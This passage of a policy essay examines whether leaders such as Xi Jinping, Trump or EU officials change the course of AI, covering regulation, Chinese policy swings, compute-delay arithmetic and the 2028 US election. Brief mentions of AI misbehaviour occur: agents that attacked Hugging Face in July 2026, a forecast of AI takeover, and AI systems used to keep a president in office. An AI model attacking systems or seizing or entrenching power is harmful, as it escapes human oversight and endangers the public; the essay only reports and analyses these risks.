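or about 12 days, to train a model at the AI Act's threshold for serious risks. At Biden's threshold, which Grok-3 had already passed, training would take four months. No single team gets the whole machine for that long, because climate scientists, physicists and others share it. JUPITER is thus very useful for research but doesn't give Europe a public rival to the leading developers.

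The election had little visible effect on this programme. In 2023, von der Leyen had promised to open European supercomputers to AI companies, and she expanded the plan in her second term.

### What developers released and disclosed

Europeans have sometimes received AI products late, but mostly because of laws other than the AI Act. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but in the EU only that July, after questions from Ireland's data protection regulator. Apple delayed AI features on European iPhones and blamed the EU's competition rules for large platforms. Meta withheld some models from the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation, and its main dispute was over using Europeans' personal data for training. All three delays began before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied.

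The Act has had a clearer effect on disclosure. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed a code of practice that explains how to comply with it. Signatories with the most powerful models send the AI Office reports on those models' risks and safeguards. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety. But at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, many of these companies had already promised to publish safety frameworks, so the Act mainly makes it harder for them to stop disclosing this information.

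The summary of training data is newer, since most leading developers had kept this information secret. In the official template, developers list the largest public datasets and the main websites they collected text from. This may help a newspaper find out whether a company used its articles, but it is little help in judging whether the model is dangerous.

### Regulation, capital or electricity?

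Europe's share of frontier development was small before the Act, and the Act has not visibly changed it. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of language models, was founded in 2023, while the Act was still under negotiation.

People who blame regulation think the law discourages companies before it applies, because investors have to guess what compliance will cost. A new European company can't spread the cost of lawyers over a billion users the way a large American one can. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real". Postponement also prolongs uncertainty, because a company planning a product for 2028 has to consider whether politicians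 will change the rules again.

Official estimates suggest paperwork is a small part of the problem. The European Commission expected its amendments to save between €297 million and €433 million, less than the price of the JUPITER supercomputer. But that estimate covers only the amendments, and leaves out any companies that moved to California or never started.

Others put more weight on funding and electricity prices. Draghi's report found that the EU raised 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% for the United States, and that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. These gaps existed long before the AI Act. They matter more for training a frontier model, which takes billions of euros and a great deal of electricity, than for writing hiring software, which the Act's high-risk rules cover.

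Britain is a useful comparison because it has no AI Act but shares Europe's expensive electricity and shortage of large investors. It attracted more private AI investment than any EU country in 2023, before the Act passed, yet no British-owned company trains frontier models either. Repealing the Act would probably not be enough, then, to create a European rival to OpenAI. The comparison doesn't show whether data protection law holds Europe back, because Britain kept most of the EU's rules on personal data when it left.

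## How leaders shape AI policy in China without elections

Xi Jinping has headed China's Communist Party since November 2012, nearly the whole period in which deep learning, the method behind today's AI, has flourished. This makes it impossible to measure how a change of top leader affects modern Chinese AI. Xi himself could still have a very large effect, since research on leaders who died in office suggests that leaders matter more in autocracies than in democracies.

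### From Hu Jintao to Xi

Xi took over from Hu Jintao almost exactly when AI research changed direction. In the autumn of 2012, a neural network from the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by such a wide margin that researchers around the world switched to deep learning. That December, the Chinese search company Baidu bid against Google for the start-up founded by the network's inventors. Google won, and Baidu announced its own deep learning institute the following month. Xi had led the party for only a few weeks, so he can hardly be credited with Baidu's bid or its institute.

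Comparing Chinese AI under Hu and under Xi therefore mostly means comparing AI before and after deep learning. Xi also inherited some of the tools he used. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, dates China's first government venture capital funds, which invest public money in young companies, to 2005, when Hu was in charge.

The distribution of power changed more clearly. Hu shared decisions with the eight other members of the party's Standing Committee, while Xi moved many decisions to party bodies that he chairs. One of these, set up in 2014, oversees internet policy. Its office, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), later drafted most of the country's rules on AI, so Xi's changes influenced who would regulate chatbots years later.

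### Counting changes in policy documents

In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, Chang, Ang and Sun (2026) measured how often Chinese policy changes and in which direction. Their method compares a paragraph from one policy document with a paragraph from a later one to determine whether both govern the same programme. If they do, it classifies the later paragraph as continuing, broadening, narrowing or reversing the earlier policy. The two steps are separate because governments often present a reversal as something else. When China abandoned its zero-Covid policy in late 2022, for example, officials justified the change in terms of economic growth.

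Chang and colleagues trained a language model on 1,000 pairs that experts had labelled by hand, then ran it on pairs of AI-related documents from 1980 to 2024.

| Label | What the later document does | Hu (2003–2012) | Xi (2013–2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | Widens coverage, adds resources or makes duties stricter | 36 | 1,147 |
| Restriction | Narrows coverage or relaxes duties | 10 | 86 |
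| Reversal | Repeals the policy or undoes an important part of it | 0 | 18 |
| Consistency | Continues the policy | 128 | 3,109 |
| Irrelevant | Governs something else | 542 | 60,951 |
| All pairs | | 716 | 65,311 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that China has not simply tightened its AI policy year after year, although Western media often suggest it has. Their labels can't fully support this conclusion, because "expansion" covers both a larger subsidy and a stricter duty on developers. The counts show that AI policies usually expanded under both leaders, but not whether companies gained or lost freedom.

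All 18 reversals came under Xi, which sounds like a striking difference between the two men. But the Hu sample is tiny. Only 174 of its pairs concern the same policy, compared with 4,360 under Xi. If reversals had been equally common under both leaders, the expected number under Hu would be

174 × 18 / 4,360 ≈ 0.7.

With so few expected, the chance of finding none is about even.

Among pairs of documents about the same policy, the later document changed the earlier one in 26% of cases under Hu and 29% under Xi. But provincial documents, which change policy less often, make up more of the Xi sample. In central documents alone, the share rose from about 31% to 53%, though the figure for Hu comes from only about 65 pairs. Central policy may have changed more often because Xi was more active or because AI had become more important.

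The evidence for a difference between levels of government is stronger. The model detected a change in 9.7% of all national pairs, 7.6% of ministerial pairs and 1.6% of provincial pairs. Excluding irrelevant pairs narrows the gap, but under Xi central documents still changed policy about twice as often as provincial ones.

The experts did not agree very well with one another, and the model agreed with them about as well. Of the 20 pairs that two experts both judged to be continuing, broadening or narrowing a policy, they gave the same label to only seven. Reversals are easier to identify because officials usually announce repeals.

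### Policy swings under one leader

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan that aimed to make China the world leader by 2030. Much of its content came from engineers. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) had already discussed big data, crowd intelligence and systems that combine people with machines, and all three became themes of the plan. Pan then led the science ministry's advisory committee for the plan, according to Georgetown University's CSET. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) reports that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

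Xi's part in the plan isn't well documented. His best-known intervention came in October 2018, when he convened the Politburo, the party's roughly two dozen top officials, to study AI. He urged scientists to strengthen basic theory, according to China Brief (2025).

Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity investment in AI rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, according to figures the Carnegie Endowment cites. China's national AI plan came out too late in 2017 to explain deals made in the first half of the year. It also created no new way of funding AI, because officials were already setting up more than 200 government venture funds a year and directed them towards AI. These funds operated in inland regions that private investors mostly avoided, so they probably affected where AI companies grew.

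Xi's personal role is clearest in the campaign against technology companies. In November 2020 Ant Group, a financial company affiliated with Alibaba, was about to sell shares in what would have been the world's largest stock market listing. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had just criticised the government, and according to *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), Xi himself decided to cancel the sale. Regulators had their own reasons to worry, since Ant arranged an enormous volume of loans and kept only about 2% of them on its own books. But they had approved the listing, and they stopped it two days before trading was due to start. Over the next year officials fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in New York.

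The campaign hit some of the companies that China needed to build large models, and it probably discouraged people from investing in them. It is harder to say how much the campaign slowed Chinese AI. Chinese developers had nothing to match ChatGPT in November 2022, but neither did developers in Europe or Japan, where governments had run no such campaign.

The CAC wrote rules on recommendation algorithms during the same period, but Xi had much less influence on these. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) attributes them to mid-level officials, academics, journalists and companies. Party officials had worried since 2017 that the news app Toutiao was choosing stories without regard to the party's priorities. In 2020 a magazine article described how delivery companies' algorithms endangered riders, and after a public outcry the CAC added protections for workers. For a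 later set of rules, Tencent persuaded regulators to use the term "deep synthesis" instead of "deepfakes", which sounded worse.

In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules on generative AI that would have required developers to ensure that their training data and their models' answers were true and accurate, which nobody knew how to do. Scholars proposed changes in articles and at round tables, and Baidu, which had just released a limited version of its chatbot, lobbied quietly. The final rules, released in July, called for developers to take effective steps to improve accuracy and exempted systems not offered to the public. The government's economic planning agency signed them directly after the CAC, which in China's bureaucracy is a sign of how much influence the planning agency had gained.

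Senior leaders may have encouraged the CAC to give way. At the end of April the Politburo, chaired by Xi, called for attention to the development of general AI as well as to its risks. Li Qiang, who had replaced Li Keqiang as premier in March, met technology companies the day before the final rules appeared. This is the only change of premier since ChatGPT's release, and it came early enough to have influenced the final rules. But Li Keqiang would probably have wanted softer rules too, because the economy was weak, youth unemployment had passed 21%, and officials had just seen how far ahead OpenAI was.

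After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Xi publicly showed support for private business. In February he met leading entrepreneurs, including Jack Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. About a week later Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. Only Xi could have convincingly told companies that his campaign against them was over. But Alibaba would probably have invested heavily anyway, because an investment of that size takes more than a week to plan and its American rivals were spending much more.

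Other investors were slower to respond. The Carnegie Endowment notes that venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier. Officials in Zhejiang province were reportedly screening DeepSeek's potential investors, and some of the company's staff had reportedly handed in their passports.

### AI Plus and the new five-year plan

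In his annual report of March 2024, Premier Li Qiang announced AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through industry and public services. He adapted it from Internet Plus, which Li Keqiang launched in 2015. Xi backed the same aim in April 2025 at a second Politburo session on AI. He also called for breakthroughs in advanced chips and basic software, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

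At first AI Plus gave no ministry specific duties, and the Carnegie Endowment compared it to a "policy meme" that officials could interpret for themselves. Liaoning province aimed to build an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Officials in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong held special meetings to carry out central instructions, according to the media research site Lingua Sinica. In August 2025 the State Council added national targets, including more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027.

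By then Xi thought the provinces were investing too much. In July he asked of AI, computing power and electric cars, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?", according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). Engadget's *Xi Jinping warns against China's overinvestment in EVs and AI* reports that he also criticised officials who start projects hastily and leave before the consequences appear. Local officials win promotion partly through visible growth. When Xi praises an industry, many of them therefore invest in it whether or not it suits their province, and it is much harder for him to control the amount of investment than to start it.

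Xi was more personally involved in the five-year plan that China's legislature adopted in March 2026, as he headed the group that drafted the party's proposals for it. The plan aims to make China a global leader in AI and other technologies. Yang and Zhang, writing just after the legislature's session, warn against seeing Chinese innovation as a product of state planning alone, since private owners control the leading AI companies.

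Some of those companies made choices that Xi later endorsed. DeepSeek and Alibaba had been releasing models for anyone to download long before July 2026. That month, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open-source AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026).

### Circumstances or the leader?

The Carnegie Endowment attributes most of these swings to circumstances. China's leaders give companies more freedom when they think the country's technology is behind and its economy is weak, and they reassert control when they feel strong. This fits the campaign of 2020 and 2021, when Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition and the economy was recovering quickly from the pandemic, as well as the softer rules of 2023. In 2025 Chinese AI looked strong but the economy didn't, and policy both loosened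 and tightened.

Xi's stated aims explain the swings less well, because they hardly changed. In both 2018 and 2025, he asked for AI that was safe, reliable and controllable. In DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, Helen Toner of CSET found the 2025 message notably consistent with earlier ones. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, thought it gave existing priorities more emphasis, but noted that the leadership was calling the risks of AI "unprecedented" for the first time.

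But another leader might have responded to the same circumstances differently. Almost any general secretary would have wanted to help AI companies in 2023, when the economy was weak and America had a clear lead. It's much less obvious that another general secretary would have taken advantage of a strong economy to punish Alibaba.

### Central direction and local initiative

Scholars disagree about how much of China's AI development Beijing directs. Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, argues that the country's AI plans mostly reflect a struggle for resources among domestic groups with economic motives, not the coherent national strategy they are commonly taken to be. Ding (2023), in *China's Uncharacteristic Approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Development*, finds that China's approach to AI has involved more companies, and relied more on open-source software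 and commercial demand, than its industrial policy usually does. Cheng (2025) finds that local governments get AI companies to follow central aims mainly by offering money rather than giving orders.

Others give Beijing a larger role. *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments* (2025) repeats a view from earlier research that the central government gives an industry its "stamp of approval", and local governments and favoured companies such as Baidu and Tencent then carry out most of the work. Chang and colleagues' findings also support a larger role for Beijing, because central bodies changed AI policy more often, while provinces mostly continued existing policy.

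Both sides accept that provinces spend much of the money and that companies build the models. They disagree about what would have happened without the signal from Beijing. The timing suggests that companies would have developed AI anyway, since they started before the 2017 plan. Provincial governments would probably have done much less, since many published their own AI strategies only after the plan came out.

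Studies based on official documents may exaggerate the centre's role, because a ministry's directive is easy to find but a mayor who ignores it leaves no document to count. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on national AI policies, points out that scholars have documented China's coordination arrangements better than what universities, companies and public services did with them.

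### A different general secretary in 2012

Li Keqiang was the most realistic alternative to Xi. Hu reportedly preferred him, and both men joined the Standing Committee in 2007, with Xi ranked one place higher. Li became premier instead, which left some record of what he wanted, though he had to work under Xi.

China would very probably have had a national AI plan if Li Keqiang had led the party instead of Xi Jinping, since Li headed the State Council, which published the 2017 plan. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent would have had the same commercial reasons to invest in AI. Any party leader would also have made chatbots follow the party's line on politics. Hu Jintao's government had already blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2009.

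Private companies might have fared better under Li. He often spoke up for them, and he could have let regulators limit Ant's lending without a campaign against the whole industry. He would have had less power to act alone if he had shared decisions as Hu did. Li would have retired as party leader in autumn 2022 under the conventions that Xi set aside, so a new general secretary would have taken office just weeks before ChatGPT appeared.

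The largest difference between Hu and Xi may have been in how the police used AI. Hu's government was already building networks of street cameras, and Chinese companies would have sold facial recognition to the police under any leader. Under Xi, however, police in Xinjiang also used a data system that flagged people for things like unusual electricity use, and officials sent some of them to detention camps. In 2014 Xi had told officials to show "absolutely no mercy" in the region, according to speeches leaked to The New York Times. Hu also responded harshly to deadly riots there in 2009 and cut off the internet for about ten months, but he did not set up mass detention camps.

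Li might even have affected how quickly China developed AI, by changing how Washington responded to China. American officials justified their chip controls partly by China's policy of using civilian technology to strengthen its military. Xi had made that policy a priority and chaired the commission in charge of it. Under a less confrontational leader, China might have kept access to the best chips for longer. But China's growing power would have worried American presidents whoever led the party, so this is the most speculative part of the comparison.

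## Whether differences between governments last

A determinist can accept that Trump, Sunak or Xi changed something about AI and still argue that the change hardly matters. The offset premise is that later leaders soon reverse such changes, or other countries and companies make up for them. To test this, we need to know how long a change lasts and whether it would have happened anyway.

### Persistence and contingency

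In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill (2022) calls these two properties persistence and contingency. A state of affairs is persistent if it lasts a long time once someone has brought it about, and contingent if it depends on a small number of specific actions. One of his examples is the extinction of the glyptodont, a giant relative of the armadillo that died out about 12,000 years ago, after people began hunting it. Its absence may last until the end of the universe. It is less clear how contingent the extinction was, because if one band of hunters had spared the animals, another would probably have killed them.

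In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) judge contingency by what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a president signs an AI safety law in 2025 that stays in force for 20 years, but her opponent would have signed the same law in 2029. The law is persistent, but only four of its 20 years depended on who won the election.

The offset premise amounts to the claim that everything leaders do either fails to last or depends little on who is in office. Stargate's data centres in Texas may stand for decades, but construction began before Trump took office, so he had little to do with them. The end of Biden's reporting duty depended heavily on Trump, but California had a partial replacement in force within a year.

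Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* criticises MacAskill for crediting the abolition of slavery to moral campaigners, such as the Quaker Benjamin Lay, without mentioning Abraham Lincoln or the leaders of Haiti's revolution. Lincoln's omission matters for a question about elections because Southern states began to secede within weeks of his victory in 1860.

### The completion conjecture

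Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) gives a more general reason to think that differences between governments fade. His technological completion conjecture is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where you pour determines where the piles rise first, but the whole box eventually fills if you keep pouring.

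The conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be too difficult to develop with any amount of effort, or people might always choose not to develop one that they could. Even if the conjecture is true, "eventually" can be a long time. Drago points out that people lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

Leaders could also matter a great deal even if Bostrom's conjecture is true, because it concerns only which capabilities people obtain. He says the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, the laws and institutions around them, and what people choose to do with them. Most government decisions about AI concern these factors.

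In a shorter article with the same title, Bostrom (2009) describes pressure from rivals much as Dafoe does. He notes that a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, would not face this pressure because it would have no outside competitor. A binding agreement between the United States and China could similarly ease the pressure on AI development.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends something close to this. In its scenario, humanity delays superintelligence (AI smarter than people in every way) until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Superintelligence still arrives, as Bostrom's conjecture predicts, but the world has more than a decade to prepare.

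### The arithmetic of delay

A short calculation shows how much time a loss of computing power costs. Suppose compute grows by a factor *g* each year and a government's policy removes a share *f* of it. The country then has 1 − *f* of what it would have had. After *t* years of growth it is back to the original level if (1 − *f*) × *g*^*t* = 1, which gives

*t* = ln(1/(1 − *f*)) / ln *g*.

If a country's compute grows fourfold a year, losing half of it sets the country back ln 2 / ln 4 years, or six months. If a policy slows growth to threefold a year for a four-year term, compute grows 81-fold instead of 256-fold. The country ends the term with less than a third of the compute it could have had, but it is only about ten months behind where it would have been.

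The table applies the formula to current growth in frontier training compute and in the computing power of newly sold chips. Epoch AI's estimate of growth in frontier training compute has a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold.

| Yearly growth in compute | Delay from losing half | Delay from a growth factor one quarter lower for four years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (frontier training) | 5.2 months | 8.6 months |
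| 4 (low end of the range) | 6 months | 10 months |
| 2.5 (new AI chips) | 9.1 months | 15.1 months |

These delays are short because growth is so fast, but they persist. If growth returns to its old rate after the term, the country stays ten months behind unless it later grows faster than it otherwise would have.

A president would need a drastic policy to slow the growth of spending on compute by a quarter, but growth can differ by that much between companies under the same president. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

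The same policy could cause a longer delay in the future if frontier compute grows more slowly. Training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI expects further lengthening to stop being worthwhile around 2027, when runs reach about nine months. Anthropic and OpenAI have also been expanding faster than the world's supply of AI compute. Epoch AI notes that once they use most of that supply, their growth will depend more directly on how fast the industry makes chips. If frontier compute then grew only 2.5-fold a year, losing half of it would cause a delay of nine months instead of five.

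### Better algorithms and borrowed models

The calculation covers only computing power, but developers can also improve models by finding better methods. Wissner-Gross (2026), in *Welcome to December 6, 2026*, reports that Anthropic trained most of this year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order and California's law. Anthropic therefore wants rules to start at 10^25. A president who limited only the largest training runs might slow progress less than calculated.

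AI has also begun to speed up its own development. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reported in November that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. According to a summary by Globaia, METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. If the pace has doubled, a country six months behind is missing what used to be a year's progress. The experiments and AI agents used in this research run on chips, so a chip shortage could also slow the search for better methods.

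Spillovers between countries reduce the effect of differences between governments. Wissner-Gross puts the best freely downloadable models three to six months behind the best closed ones. A country with no developers of its own could therefore stay within about half a year of the best AI, as long as someone keeps releasing such models. But it would not own the models it relied on, and its government would have far less say over how they work.

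### When a few months matter

A delay of five months can matter if rivals are close. American models have led Chinese ones by about seven months on average, so if American developers lost half their compute, that delay could cut their lead to about two months. The seven-month lead would also let an American developer stop for several months to fix a dangerous model without falling behind.

Defenders against hacking need time too. Epoch AI finds that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, so by that estimate anyone might have been able to download a comparable model by about November. In the meantime, companies with early access could repair flaws before most attackers had as good a tool. A government that decides who gets access, as Trump's did in June, can therefore affect security even if its restrictions last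 less than a year.

Legislation takes longer. A ten-month delay in AI development would cover more than half of the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect. The delay would achieve little if officials did not use the time.

The order in which AI tools are developed could also determine who has economic power. Drago favours tools that help workers instead of replacing them, and thinks these have to come first because workers can pay for them only while they still have incomes. If enough people lost their jobs first, the market for those tools might never develop. This argument is speculative, but if it is right, a temporary difference in timing could have permanent effects.

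### What a successor can undo

| What a leader has done | How a successor could reverse it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Signed an executive order | Sign another | Anything companies did in the meantime |
| Allowed chip exports | Refuse new licences | Chips already delivered |
| Let developers publish a model's weights | No practical way | Every copy people have made |
| Subsidised a chip factory | Stop further payments | The factory and its trained workers |
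| Driven researchers abroad | Offer visas and grants | A shortage that lasts for years |
| Abolished an agency | Create it again | Lost staff, records and working relationships |

Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that make up a model. Once people have copied them, no government can recall them. Most published models soon matter less as better ones appear, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would remain dangerous however outdated it was. American leaders have not yet differed much on publishing weights. In July 2024 Biden's Commerce Department advised against restricting it for now, and Trump's 2025 action plan encouraged developers to do it.

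Delivered chips are nearly as hard to take back as a factory, but they lose importance faster. If the computing power used for frontier training runs grows fivefold each year, a cluster big enough for one today will have only a twenty-fifth of the computing power needed in two years.

Most American AI policy consists of executive orders, which a later president can revoke. This supports the premise that successive governments offset each other's rules, but gives much less support to the idea that they offset what people built, published or abandoned while those rules were in force.

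### One term or many

A later election can offset a president's mistakes only if it happens before the decisive AI systems are built. Forecasts of when they will be built differ so much that the election could come far too late or decades before them.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, ten months before Trump's term ends. At the Hinton Lectures in November, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected slower progress. They were asked when AI would outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the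 median superforecaster 2047.

These forecasts concern different things, so they aren't directly comparable, but the number of American presidential elections before each date varies widely. There are none before March 2028, one before Christiano's three years end, five before 2047 and six before 2050. Nobody in China will vote for a new leader in any of these periods.

Each election gives a successor another chance to correct a mistake or drop a good policy. An international agreement to delay superintelligence until 2040 would have to survive the presidential elections of 2028, 2032 and 2036. If each election carried a 25% risk that the winner would abandon the agreement, its chance of surviving all three would be 0.75³, or about 42%.

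Advanced AI might also weaken the correction that elections provide. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power and that AI removes those limitations. Presidents have always needed officials to carry out their orders, and officials can refuse, resign or tell a journalist. A president with obedient AI systems would need fewer officials. If he used such systems to avoid losing office, scheduled elections would no longer provide a correction.

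### If Harris had won in 2024

The 2024 election is a single test of the offset premise. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, calls AI policy "a total nonfactor" in that race, so few voters chose between the candidates because of it. The election's result may still have changed all four outcomes.

| Outcome | Likely difference under Harris | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Little in 2025, perhaps slower from late 2026 | Good for 2025; guesswork after that |
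| Place and ownership | No H200 sales to China, fewer chips for the Gulf | Good for the rules; weaker for where chips ended up |
| Use | Probably no designation of Anthropic as a security risk | Moderate |
| Safeguards | Reporting duty stays; stricter response to AI incidents | Good for the duty; guesswork for the response |

A different president might have affected the speed of AI development most in September 2026, when the leaders of all the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. Trump called the opposition to AI "a SICK conspiracy" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that he resisted a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage. Harris might have supported the companies' call. But Republicans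 would probably still have controlled the Senate, because they gained seats in 2024 in West Virginia and Montana, where no Democratic presidential candidate had a realistic chance. She would have needed their votes to pass a law, and she would have faced the same worry about China.

The delay formula gives a rough estimate of the H200 decision's effect. Nvidia's reported sales suggest that about 90,000 of the chips reached China, while Huawei planned to make the equivalent of about 475,000 in 2026. If these were China's only new chips, the H200s would be 16% of its supply. At growth of 2.5 times a year, losing them would have set China back about two months. Counting chips from other Chinese makers would shorten that delay. If all 879,000 licensed chips had been H200s and had arrived, the same calculation would give nearly 14 months, so Beijing's restrictions offset most of the effect.

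The guesses about 2026 are weaker than those about 2025, because differences accumulate. Under another president, companies would have signed different contracts and run different tests, and there is no particular reason to think that the same agents would have attacked Hugging Face that July. Something similar would probably have happened, perhaps months earlier or later, because the developers would have been building much the same systems.

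The midterms may also partly offset the effect of the 2024 election. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, so Harris would probably have faced a more Republican Congress from January 2027, whereas Trump will face a Democratic one.

### The case that 2028 is pivotal

Several writers expect the next presidential election to matter more for AI than the last. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, has a series on it called *2028: The AI Election*. McGuire predicts that AI will be the most important issue. Gardels, in *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, thinks the campaign will center on how candidates would cope with the upheaval AI causes. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), in *Special Edition*, compares the election to the one in 1932, when Americans elected Franklin Roosevelt during the Depression. His view deserves some caution because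 OpenAI would like to influence what the candidates promise.

The 1932 election is still a useful comparison because it led to at least one very persistent difference. Roosevelt signed the Social Security Act in 1935, and Americans still receive pensions under it. It is harder to say how much that difference depended on his election. Germany had had state pensions since 1889 and Britain since 1909, so the United States would probably have introduced them at some point under someone else.

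Polls give mixed evidence about how much voters care about AI and data centres. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% of respondents named either as their most important issue in a New York Times/Siena poll before the midterms. But *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 42% of registered voters said limiting data centres was very important or the most important issue to them. Respondents could name any issue in the first poll but were asked directly about data centres in the second, which makes people more likely to call them important.

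If the candidates agree on an issue, the election result may not matter for it, even if the issue dominates the campaign. Ortutay and Sanders report that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast and that few think either party handles it better, so both parties have a reason to promise similar safeguards. But Vice-President Vance, a leading potential Republican candidate, has so far resisted doing so. When AI executives asked for government oversight in September, he said it felt like a "Trojan horse". Stokel-Walker says Vance worries that large companies want rules that would shut out smaller competitors.

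The Democratic primaries could matter as much as the general election. Irwin and colleagues expect the party to split over AI, because very different kinds of Democrats won in 2026. Gavin Newsom, a possible candidate, vetoed a strict AI safety bill and signed a milder one, while Bernie Sanders and his allies want to ban superintelligence. A Democrat with Sanders's policy would differ more from Newsom on AI than Newsom might differ from a cautious Republican.

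How much the 2028 election matters also depends on timing. The winner will take office on 20 January 2029. If companies automate AI research in March 2028, as OpenAI hopes, Trump will make some of the most important decisions. If the median superforecaster's date of 2047 is right, there will be four more presidential elections before then. The 2028 election is most likely to be pivotal if the hardest decisions to reverse are made between 2029 and 2033.
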